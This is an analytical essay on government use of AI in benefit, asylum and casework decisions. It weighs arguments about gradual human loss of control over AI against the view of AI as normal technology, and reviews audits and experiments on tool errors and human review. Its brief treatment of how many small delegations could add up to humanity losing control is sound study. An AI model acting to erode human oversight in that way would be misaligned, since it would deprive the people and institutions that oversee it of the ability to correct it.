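Bovens and Zouridis's history weakens the claim that current AI has created a new kind of problem, and it shows that humans can keep a good deal of control after automation. Parliament wrote the detailed rules for student grants, and a court rejected the way the designers had programmed travel expenses. But Bovens and Zouridis called the transformation "insidious" because politicians approved the changes one by one without ever debating whether they wanted the result. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly cite that as support.

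Language models may also make it harder to hold designers responsible. Someone chose each branch of a Dutch decision tree, and a court could read that branch and reject it. A language model's treatment of depression claims isn't written out like this, and the company that trained the model may never have considered such claims.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent actors in it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that a more capable model affects society only after a long chain of events. Companies must turn the model into products, users must learn to work with them, and organizations and laws must adapt. People can intervene at each stage, and better models do not remove these obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor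 also think humans can control AI systems without first giving those systems the right goals, partly because many limits on a system's power lie outside it.

Courts and agencies limit an AI tool's power in many ways. A tool that drafts refusals cannot increase its own budget, overrule a tribunal or give itself legal authority to refuse claims. Air traffic control, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing are plain. If institutions change this slowly, governments should have time to notice mistakes.

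But the same slowness can also weaken control, because an agency that takes ten years to install a system may need another ten to replace it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people exercise much of their control when organizations put AI to use, which is when an office with a long backlog has the least time for testing and debate. *AI is not normal technology* makes a different objection, that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

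Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, the capacity to adapt to harms that nobody predicted. They do not claim that AI is harmless or that governments should leave it alone. A review in the online law journal Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws against the harms of today's AI. Someone could accept their whole argument and still want strict rules for benefit decisions.

### Whose control is lost

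A tool can shift power from some people to others. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI could greatly strengthen the US president. DiNapoli (2026) quotes Rozenshtein's claim that the real constraint on presidential power "has always been practical, not constitutional". A president cannot supervise millions of employees, and some of them delay carrying out orders. If software did their work, a president's order could take effect everywhere at once. The paper's abstract, as circulated by the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), also mentions near-perfect automated enforcement of laws.

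In that case, humans would still be in control, but fewer of them would share it. A minister who can tighten a benefit rule overnight, without having to persuade 5,000 caseworkers to apply it, has more control, and the caseworkers and claimants have less.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* predicts almost the opposite, that automation will entrench the bureaucracy and make it harder for elected leaders to remove. It cites a US government inventory of 3,611 AI uses in April 2026, about half of them in operation or being trialed. This count is evidence of broad adoption, but it doesn't show who gains from it.

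It is clearer to ask about each group separately:

- Claimants lose control when they cannot explain their situation to anyone able to act on it. The Dutch driver with a missing road sign is an example. Parliament had chosen fixed fines, so the driver's loss was the legislature's gain.
- Front-line staff lose control when their job shrinks to pressing a button. This can be bad for people with unusual cases and good for the girl who could sew.
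- Legislatures lose control when designers or ministers settle questions that the law left open. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress should have to approve advanced AI before the executive branch uses it in the functions most open to abuse.
- Everyone loses control only if no minister, legislature, company or public movement can redirect the system any longer. This is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

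The first three losses can occur without the fourth. Private suppliers may also gain influence. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant imagined people delegating key decisions to tools from the top two AI companies, which would increase those companies' influence.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests how smaller losses of control might add up. Humanity has no central authority that could lose control all at once, and it has survived partly because its many institutions tend to fail in different ways. A long series of delegations, many of them sensible, could gradually remove this protection. For example, if 50 agencies rely on one company's model, a single defect could affect all of them in the same week.

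### What evidence would favor each side

The gradual-loss argument would gain support if agencies adopted an AI tool, cut experienced staff, and then could no longer work without the tool. It would be stronger still if an agency knew a tool was seriously faulty but kept it because the backlog would otherwise return. The pattern would have to appear in many agencies and under governments of different parties. If it appeared only in agencies under one government, that government's policy would be a simpler explanation.

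Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if agencies found faults through ordinary audits, fixed them and withdrew bad tools without service collapsing. Governments have already withdrawn some tools, but abandoning a small pilot is much weaker evidence than giving up a system that handles half of an agency's cases.

If control is mainly passing to ministers, a new minister should be able to reverse a predecessor's rule faster after automation than before. Suppose a rule change took six months when the agency had to retrain its staff. If it now takes two weeks, the minister has gained power. If it takes two years because only the supplier understands the system, the minister has lost power too, and the supplier has probably gained it. Agencies could check this fairly easily by recording when each law changed and when their decisions first reflected the change.

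## Do test results still hold when a tool is used more widely?

An ordinary audit can catch a faulty tool only if someone checks the tool on the work it now does. Three agencies have left enough on record to compare what they tested with what they later used: VA, the Home Office and the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), New Zealand's public accident insurer, which pays weekly compensation to people whose injuries keep them from working.

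| Tool | What the agency tested | What it went on to use | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA's evidence sheets | Requests for a higher blood-pressure rating, at one office from December 2021 | 56 more diagnostic codes and eight offices by January 2023, and later more than 170 codes | Cases and scale |
| The Home Office's interview summaries | Summaries that specialists had checked one by one, in two units during 2024 | Mostly unchecked summaries, for all asylum caseworkers from April 2026 | Procedure and scale |
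| ACC's HICO tool | People on compensation for 70 to 365 days | People on compensation for 50 days or more | Cases |

Scale alone should not make a tool less accurate. If an office uses the tool in the same way on ten times as many cases of the same kind, it should get about ten times as many errors. The test result becomes doubtful when the cases or the procedure also change, as happened in all three agencies.

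### VA's blood-pressure sheets

VA started with high blood pressure because the rating depends on measured readings, which software can search for. This was a sensible choice for a first trial, but even a perfect result would have been weak evidence that the software would work for conditions whose ratings depend on a doctor's description of symptoms.

The project completed only 183 of these claims between December 2021 and September 2022. VA OIG examined 30 of the 97 finished by May and 30 of the 86 finished later. It found faults on 11 sheets in the earlier group and 17 in the later one. Samples this small can differ by that much through chance, but there was no sign of improvement. One sheet listed a reading from January 1902, almost 58 years before the veteran was born, and presented oxygen levels as blood pressure. Another left out one of the three readings that a medical center took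 on one day. The official apparently relied on the other two and granted an increase that the full record did not support.

Each group had eight of the 16 wrong decisions. The auditors mainly blamed guidance about the number of readings. In December 2021 a project leader told staff by email that a single reading could be enough if it agreed with the other evidence. VA's manual requires three readings when a veteran has an examination for this kind of claim. VA's lawyers saw little legal risk in relying on one, but the department's own health service advised in a medical opinion that one was not enough. In January 2023 the department settled on three. Its reviewers then rechecked 35 claims that staff had decided on a single reading and found that 27 needed correcting.

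So the pilot gave staff a new tool and a looser rule about evidence at the same time. Staff told the auditors that they would have decided claims differently outside the project. VA replied that there was no direct link between the accuracy of decisions and its decision-support technology. The audit partly supports this, because the guidance did more damage than the sheets. But the claim with the missing reading shows how a bad sheet could lead to a bad decision. VA expanded the project to eight offices before it corrected the rule.

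VA has reported that its staff decide about 6% of issues wrongly nationwide. The auditors' 27% is far higher, and the two figures can be roughly compared because each of these claims involved a single issue. However, they come from different years and reviewers, and the national figure covers every kind of condition. The audit had no comparison group of blood-pressure claims that staff decided without the sheets, so we can't tell from it how much worse the project was than ordinary work.

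VA also objected that the auditors had judged an unfinished product. In December 2022, after the period the auditors examined, VA completed its plan for testing automation in stages. Even after VA added new claim types and sites, the project handled less than 8% of blood-pressure claims nationwide.

Expanding in stages is a good way to test a tool if the agency measures accuracy at each stage. But VA had added asthma and sleep apnea seven months before it finished the plan, and in February 2023 it still planned to check the accuracy of the project's decisions only through its ordinary quality reviews. The employees who blamed the tool in Hogan's article use it every day and are well placed to notice faults, but their accounts are not enough to estimate an error rate for the codes that VA has added since the pilot.

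### What a sample of 60 can establish

If a random sample of *n* cases contains a share *p* of errors, the standard error, which measures how far chance alone is likely to have moved the result, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 16 errors in 60 claims, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the result, or about 11 points either side of 27%. A calculation better suited to small samples gives a 95% interval of about 17% to 39%. Even at the bottom of that range, VA would have decided about one in six of these claims wrongly.

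The interval accounts only for chance in which claims the auditors drew, not for differences between blood pressure and asthma claims, or between the Boise office and one with less experienced staff. Even if the auditors had read all 183 claims, they would have learned nothing about the other 56 codes.

VA's ordinary quality reviews had covered three of the 183 decisions and found no errors. If 27% of the decisions were wrong, three chosen at random would all be correct about 39% of the time (0.73³), so the reviews were very weak evidence that the decisions were accurate.

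The reviewers in the internal review that reported 100% accuracy apparently missed faults. They covered 167 of the 183 sheets, so the choice of sheets is unlikely to explain their result. The auditors found faults on 28 of their 60 sheets, and at that rate the internal reviewers should have found faults on nearly 80. VA's managers could not explain why the reviewers found none, but suggested that local quality staff might not have known enough about automation to judge it. An agency can test for this problem by adding a few sheets with known errors without telling the reviewers. If they pass those too, their accuracy figure is unreliable, however many sheets they review.

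### Survivors' claims that no official sees

VA's software for survivors' claims automates much more than the evidence sheets do. When a claim meets all its rules, the software grants the benefit, sets the payment and writes the letter, with no official involved. This end-to-end automation is fairly cautious, because the software cannot refuse anyone and sends claims it can't grant to staff.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 claims granted from September 2023 to August 2024. The evidence supported most of these decisions, but nearly all had at least one legal or procedural defect. Most listed only the death certificate as evidence. About 7,000 letters omitted the facts VA had accepted in the survivor's favor. Those facts normally bind the department if the survivor makes a later claim.

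For most families, the errors were less serious than "nearly all defective" suggests. About 6,500 of the decisions came with an internal form that listed disabilities in the wrong order, which does not change what anyone receives. Almost all the decisions also lacked a long explanation that VA's manual required at the time. Human staff had often left it out too, and VA dropped the requirement in March 2025, the month the auditors presented their findings. A count that combines formatting errors with missing legal notice is a poor measure of whether the software works.

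The share of wrong payments is more useful. The auditors found 9 in a sample of 160, but they had deliberately drawn half of the sample from deaths involving high blood pressure, which made up only about an eighth of the grants. Each file in that half therefore represents about 12 grants, and each file in the other half about 90. After weighting, the auditors estimated that 418 payments, or about 5%, were wrong, with a 90% interval from 124 to 713. Because one more faulty file could have added 90 to the total, they reported only a cautious minimum of about 190, or 2%. In dollars, their best estimate was $6.7 million and their minimum $2.7 million, counting both underpayments and overpayments.

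Some of the defects would have been very easy to find. In April 2020, just before the date VA staff gave for the start of this automation, a VA analyst reported that the decisions listed only the death certificate. The department closed the report the same month without changing anything. Since the software made this omission almost every time, anyone who checked two or three letters against the law would have seen it. Wrong payments are harder to find, because if 5% of files contain one, a reviewer must read 59 random files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

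VA's checklist for automated grants covered whether the software had read the data correctly and reached the right outcome. It did not cover the legal content of the letters, even though VA relied on the software to give recipients proper legal notice. VA defended having a separate checklist by saying that software does not vary from case to case as people do. That is a fair reason to read fewer letters, but not to leave legal requirements out of the check.

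Congress may not have known that software was granting these claims by itself. The PACT Act of 2022 required VA to send Congress a modernization plan explaining how it would apply certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that staff should continue to make the decisions that grant benefits. Neither the plan VA sent in 2023 nor its 2024 supplement disclosed that some grants involved no human.

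VA's lawyers had advised in August 2022 that these principles were aspirations and did not forbid automatic payments to survivors. They may well be right that "should" is not binding. But the act did require a description, and a department that departs from a principle can still tell Congress so.

VA maintains that its automated decisions comply with the law, though it promised better letters by the end of October 2026. It also planned to move the work to a new software platform in April 2026. The auditors had found similar errors in 20 decisions from the autumn of 2025, but the old platform produced those decisions. The new platform needs its own test because the old error rate doesn't show how often the new one makes errors.

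### The trial of asylum summaries

British asylum interviews can produce transcripts of 50 pages or more, which caseworkers must read before deciding a claim. The Home Office developed one tool to summarize these transcripts and another to search its guidance on conditions in different countries. Both use OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, according to the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organization.

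The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a trial of the summaries in two decision-making units, chosen because they were available. For eight weeks from May 2024, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. The trial resumed for another eight weeks in September, with 45 caseworkers using the tool and 15 working without it. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with summaries spent 23 minutes less on each transcript, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

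The saving is plausible, but the trial could not measure it very precisely. Caseworkers recorded their own data, and the Home Office does not report a margin of error or say that it chose at random who would use the tool, so the faster readers may have ended up in one group. The survey evidence is weaker. Of the 26 people who answered after the first eight weeks, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. Six (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. Even if the 26 had been a random sample of caseworkers, the true share could have been anywhere from 11% to 42%.

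The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions, because reviewers who checked some decisions from both groups passed a similar share of each. The tool may have done no harm, but a trial of this size could also have missed several additional bad decisions in every hundred. If a quarter of ordinary decisions fall short of the standard, reviewers checking all 429 logged cases would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 14 percentage points or more, and they did not check all of them. Decisions by the same caseworker also tend to resemble each other, so the sample gives less information than the same number of independent decisions would.

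Quality was already poor without the tool. Tuckett (2026), the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, found in *An inspection of asylum casework* that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for more than two years. The target was for at least 75% of decisions and interviews to receive one of the top two scores. Tuckett concluded that the high priority given to cutting the queue had damaged the quality of decisions, as had rushed recruitment and shortened training. This is unusually direct evidence that a backlog can lead an agency to neglect quality. The inspection ended before the tool's summaries came into general use, so they cannot explain the missed targets. But an agency that had let its checks on staff work slip was poorly placed to supervise a new tool.

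### What changed when the summaries went live

During the trial, technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The findings on decision quality therefore describe the tool combined with specialist checks. Caseworkers rarely had to deal with a bad summary, and only when the specialists had missed it.

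This check would be hard to keep up in everyday use. To find out whether a summary is complete, a specialist has to compare it with the transcript. If that takes more than 23 minutes, it uses more time than the summary saves. Lipsky expected successful pilots to lose their time-consuming parts in this way.

The summaries went live for asylum caseworkers on 27 April 2026. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the responsible minister said the department was still setting out its approach to evaluating them (Norris, 2026). The department had known for a year that this would be needed, because its own evaluation had recommended continuous monitoring from the start of any rollout and a full evaluation afterwards. The Home Office had also promised follow-up evaluations "in due course" in an earlier written answer, also titled *Asylum*.

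Norris defended the arrangement by saying that the tool cannot decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence. Caseworkers are also regularly checked on whether they have considered every document. These safeguards are real, but they apply to the caseworker's decision rather than the summary. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the 23 minutes came out of the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts, and argues that they save time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes a little too far, because people can read a long document faster when they already know what it is about. Still, nobody has shown that caseworkers save the full 23 minutes while reading as carefully as before.

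Most of what is known about the summaries since April comes from the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. It draws on parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom-of-information requests. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 45 (22%) failed. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* adds that 56 summaries went to a second stage of checking and 30 of those failed, which is 15% of the original 203.

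The Open Rights Group compares these figures with the 9% from the trial and concludes that the error rate has gone up. If the specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% intervals (17% to 28% for the first stage and 11% to 20% for the second) are both above 9%. But it is unclear whether they did. The Open Rights Group calls the method "dip sampling", which means looking at a few cases, not necessarily chosen at random. If the specialists concentrated on summaries that looked odd, the true rate would be lower.

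The definition of a failure has changed too. In the trial, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had information missing. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's description of the current test, under which a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores 2 or less for consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out important facts, but a summary cannot fail on that score alone. The newer test may be stricter in some ways, since an accurate summary can still fail for not being useful. It seems more lenient on omissions, which can be the most serious kind of error in an asylum claim. For example, a summary could be true in every sentence but leave out the arrest that explains why someone fled.

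Illingworth reports that 139 summaries passed. Together with the 45 failures, that accounts for 184 summaries and leaves 19 without a published result.

The claim that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries is uncertain because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The figure is based on one summary for each of about 70,000 cases, a total estimated from an average of 17,515 cases a month. Only 32,401 cases were waiting for a first decision at the end of June, less than half that total, so the estimate may count some cases more than once. If the tool produced 20,000 summaries, the specialists checked about 1%.

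The size of a sample also matters more than the percentage of summaries it covers. A random sample of 203 is about equally informative whether it comes from 20,000 summaries or 70,000. It would be large enough to show that something is wrong, but not to compare claimants from different countries, and it would not help people whose summaries nobody checked. In the trial, a failed summary never reached a caseworker. If even 10% of 20,000 summaries are faulty, about 2,000 cases now go ahead with a faulty summary, and the Home Office relies on caseworkers to notice.

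The Home Office has few other ways of finding out. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. At least in the trial, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Claimants are best placed to spot a missing fact, but they do not see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that it has used AI on their claim.

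In the trial, users of the search tool saved an average of 37 minutes a case. All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since July 2025. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that specialists were still testing it, but by August another minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

The Open Rights Group also doubts that the tools save time overall. It found that the average number of first decisions a month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period a year earlier, while the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. These figures don't show that the summaries slowed anyone down, because the queue had become much shorter by then, and staffing or the mix of cases may have changed. But the 23 minutes have not yet led to an obvious improvement in the department's output.

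### ACC's reviews of long-term claims

ACC tried out its HICO tool on people who had received weekly compensation for between 70 and 365 days. It then used the tool for anyone who had received it for 50 days or more, which extended the range at both ends. People who have been off work for seven weeks include many who will soon recover anyway and others who are still healing from surgery. People still receiving compensation after a year are more likely to have injuries that will never fully heal. A tool that works well for the people in between could be wrong about both groups.

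Recommendations to suspend payments rose from 15% to 23.5% of the claims reviewed. This increase doesn't show how often the recommendations were right, but an organization that wants fewer people on long-term compensation could easily regard it as success.

Suppose 6 of the original 150 recommendations were wrong, or 4%. If the 85 additional ones were all correct, the share of wrong recommendations would fall below 3%. If 40 of the 85 were wrong, it would rise to about 20%. The suspension rate would be 23.5% either way. The suspension rate could also go up because reviewers had become stricter, or because the reviews now included people who were about to return to work anyway. To find out which of these happened, ACC would need independent doctors to reassess a random selection of the people reviewed.

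ACC was under pressure to reduce the number of long-term claims, but the lack of these reviews did not delay anyone's decision. The case is therefore evidence that an agency may use a tool beyond the group in its trial, but not that a backlog of people waiting for decisions caused it to do so. The case more closely resembles an enforcement backlog.

### How many files a new test needs

An agency might reply that it cannot repeat a full trial every time it adds a group of cases. VA would have had to examine 3,360 claims to cover 60 for each of the 56 codes it added. At four hours per claim, that would have taken one official six and a half years.

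A much smaller test can still find the worst failures. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a tool makes mistakes in 2% of cases for 50 of the codes and in half of all cases for the other six. The average error rate is about 7%, which might look acceptable to a manager who saw only that figure. Suppose the agency then checks five random files for each code, 280 in total, and looks again at any code with errors in two or more files. It would catch each of the six bad codes 81% of the time, so it would probably find about five of them, and it would hardly ever flag a good code by mistake. The work would take one official 28 weeks, or a team of seven about a month.

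Five files per code are far too few to detect a milder problem. If a code had a 10% error rate, a sample of five would include two or more faulty files only about 8% of the time. Samples this small may be tolerable while the tool helps staff find evidence for a claim, but the agency would need much larger ones before using it to decide whose payments should stop.

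## Can overloaded staff catch the tool's errors?

When concerns arise about a tool's mistakes, agencies usually point to human review, as VA did with its evidence sheets and the Home Office did with its asylum summaries. The protection this review gives people depends on how many of the tool's errors staff find.

Let *N* be the number of cases, *e* the tool's error rate and *d* the share of its errors that staff catch. The number of errors that reach people is

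*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*).

A tool with a 10% error rate makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases. If staff catch 80% of them, 200 get through. If the workload grows and staff catch only 40%, 600 get through, even though the tool hasn't changed.

An agency could buy a more accurate tool and still let more errors through if staff trust it more and catch fewer of its errors. Suppose a new version halves the error rate to 5%, but *d*, the share of errors staff catch, drops from 80% to 40%. Across 10,000 cases, undetected errors would rise from 200 to 300, even though the tool's measured accuracy would improve.

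Staff can also do harm by overruling the tool when it is right. If they do this in a share *f* of the cases it gets right, the total number of wrong decisions is

*N* × [*e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*].

Even if *f* were only 2%, staff would add 180 errors of their own (2% of 9,000) to the 200 they miss. An official who rejected everything the tool produced would catch all its errors, but the review would be useless.

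### Checking uses up the time the tool saves

British asylum caseworkers saved time by spending less of it on transcripts, which they are still supposed to read in full. Any office that wants both a large time saving and a full check has the same difficulty. In the invented benefits office, where a case takes four hours, suppose officials spend 150 minutes reading the file and a summary takes 15 minutes to read. If the summary replaces the file, a case takes 105 minutes. If officials read the summary and then the whole file as carefully as before, it takes 255 minutes, 15 minutes longer than without the tool.

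Time pressure may also make people more willing to accept bad advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) asked members of the public to prescribe medicines to fictional aliens by following written rules. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. The researchers measured how often people accepted the inferior and wrong recommendations.

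In the first experiment, 159 people worked some shifts with a countdown and some without. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, people accepted 51% of the poor recommendations without the countdown and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who had worked with the countdown kept hurrying after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The second experiment avoided this by giving each of 316 people either a countdown throughout or none. There, the countdown clearly increased acceptance of poor advice.

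The researchers also tried a well-known remedy, making people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the first experiment, people who did this without a countdown accepted 37% of the poor recommendations instead of 51%. But they took 65 seconds per puzzle, compared with 48 seconds for people who saw the advice at once and 63 seconds for people who had no AI. They were much more accurate than the people without AI, but no faster. An office that bought a tool to shorten its queue would probably drop this safeguard soon.

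The alien medicine task differs greatly from casework. Officials know their subject, which should help them notice mistakes. But they may have to explain a missed quota to a manager, whereas participants faced no consequences for letting the countdown run out.

### Green's case against relying on human review

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasize the official's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that people cannot do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make poor tools look safe enough to use.

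Green cites many studies in which people accepted bad advice or rejected good advice. London police officers using live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and several studies found judges were harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces people's deference to automated systems but does not eliminate it. Explaining a tool's recommendations, another popular remedy, can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

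Better training may not solve the problem behind these findings. An agency usually adopts a tool because it does some task better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check how well it did that task. Green thinks judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making a prediction oneself.

This argument is most convincing for predictions about people. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, so the judge has little to check a risk score against. But if a summary gives the wrong date for an injury, an official can find the right one in the medical records. Green wrote before government offices had begun using language models widely, and most of the evidence in the article concerns predictions.

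In a pair of experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They showed no sign of deferring more to an algorithm than to a human expert, but they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. If officials behave like this, *d* will be lower for some groups of claimants than for others, and an office that measures only the average will miss the difference.

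### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions modeled on mistakes agencies commonly make. Thirty-one worked alone, while 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, making them always right for some caseworkers and right only 53% of the time for others.

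Caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly on their own, 57% with the least accurate chatbots (73% accurate or less), and 76% with the most accurate (at least 96%). Even mediocre advice helped on average, mostly because the questions were hard.

On the 35 questions where caseworkers were shown wrong suggestions, their accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from the 38% they managed alone. On the easy questions among these, it fell from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers evidently gave up an answer they would otherwise have got right. Their opinions of their chatbot were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (correlation 0.04). They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and those with inaccurate chatbots were not significantly more cautious.

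On those 35 questions, caseworkers gave the right answer only about 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, and 73% of the time when it was right. If a chatbot with a 10% error rate advised them on 10,000 such questions, they would answer incorrectly on about 800 of the 1,000 it got wrong and about 2,430 of the 9,000 it got right. That makes roughly 3,230 wrong answers, compared with 6,200 without the chatbot. A tool can therefore help a great deal even if its users rarely catch its mistakes.

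The chatbot helps most with questions that staff find difficult. On hard questions, correct suggestions raised accuracy by about 45 percentage points and incorrect ones lowered it by about 9, so a chatbot would do more good than harm even if it were wrong 80% of the time. On easy questions, correct suggestions raised accuracy by only about 10 points and incorrect ones lowered it by about 45, so a chatbot would do more harm than good if it were wrong more than about 19% of the time. The 19% figure is very rough because the study had only four easy questions with incorrect suggestions. But the pattern suggests an agency should demand much more accuracy from a tool on work its staff already do well.

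Caseworkers took about as long per question with the suggestions (37 seconds) as without them (38 seconds). More than a third of the caseworkers also failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because inattention is part of ordinary work.

### Law students with cited evidence

An official can save time and still check the tool if confirming an answer is quicker than finding it. A study of debt cases in Los Angeles tested a tool designed to make this possible. Staff at the county's main trial court receive up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments, which creditors seek when the person they have sued does not respond. Staff have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements, and the files average about 55 pages.

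Overloaded staff already miss errors in these cases when no AI is involved. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 judgments that the court had granted and concluded that it should have refused 4% outright and awarded less money in another 10%. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough for a refusal, but the court had refused none over the requirements the researchers checked.

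The researchers built an assistant that uses a language model to decide whether a file meets each requirement. The model first picks out the passages and tables it needs. Ordinary software then searches the original file for each one and discards any it can't find, so the model can't cite invented evidence. Users see the assistant's answer beside the quotations and can open the page they came from.

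Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. With it, their accuracy on the average requirement rose from about 88% to 94%, and their time fell from about 49 seconds to 37. They noticed 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much, compared with 11 of 18 for students working alone. But for the most serious defects, the counts were 9 of 11 with the assistant and 8 of 11 without it.

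The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong answers on points that students working alone had got right. Students who used the assistant were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements and slightly less accurate on the other. Most of their improvement over unaided students therefore came from the assistant, and their checking added a little.

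Students in the test also had more time than court staff do, with up to ten minutes per case. Even with the assistant, they took slightly longer than court staff have, since seven requirements at 37 seconds each come to more than four minutes. Court staff are more experienced and might be faster, but nobody has yet tested the assistant with them at their usual pace. Worledge and colleagues present their result as a reason to run such a test.

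Citations are also limited because they let the user check what the assistant found, but not what it missed on pages it never cited.

Some omissions are hard to detect because recognizing them takes professional judgment. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency to test whether language models could track families' progress from caseworkers' notes. The models could help track progress towards planned goals, but they missed developments that a trained social worker would have to interpret, which were the cases where staff most wanted help. If a tool's errors are concentrated in cases like these, staff have to find them in the cases that take longest to check.

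### Child-protection staff who overruled wrong scores

The best evidence in favor of human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has given most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that the child will end up in foster care, it marks the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

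For some time the tool misread certain records and displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.

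The staff seem to have chosen well. When investigators visited families in that range whose scores had been too low, they opened a case for more than half, compared with about 15% of other families in the range.

These figures don't give a value for *d*. A worker might have had a good reason to investigate a family that the tool had marked by mistake, so the 57% includes some correct decisions. The 9-point difference is also fairly modest, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. But the workers clearly did not just follow the score they were shown.

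De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the staff's ability to catch the tool's errors to the conditions in which they worked. Staff knew what the caller had said, which was not part of the tool's data. They also had time to look up the family's records in a separate system that still showed the correct information. And they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether people hired later, who have always had a score to look at, would do as well. If experienced staff leave, an agency's error rate could rise years after it adopted a tool.

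*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 4,681 cases in another American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate, and they usually had only minutes for each family. For a randomly selected share of cases, the teams could look at a score similar to Allegheny's, and they did so at least 73% of the time.

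When a score was available, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest they spent less effort on piecing together a family's history and more on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would have done worse making the decisions alone.

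This result is encouraging because these teams were short of time, unlike the law students in Los Angeles. But several people discussed each case, and they had information that the algorithm lacked. A single official with a summary and 30 waiting files has neither advantage. The trial also measured whether the score improved decisions overall, not how often the teams caught a wrong score.

The Allegheny study contradicts the strongest form of Green's claim, since staff there caught many errors. Green acknowledges that study but considers it an exception. The food-stamp experiment, which involved a test rather than real clients, shows how badly review can go when people have only their memory to check the tool against.

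### Does human review excuse weak tools?

Green's other claim, that the promise of human review helps weak tools gain acceptance, is harder to test. In one of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The Austrian employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that assesses job seekers, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticized it. In both cases, the agency took credit for the technology and left front-line staff responsible for its faults.

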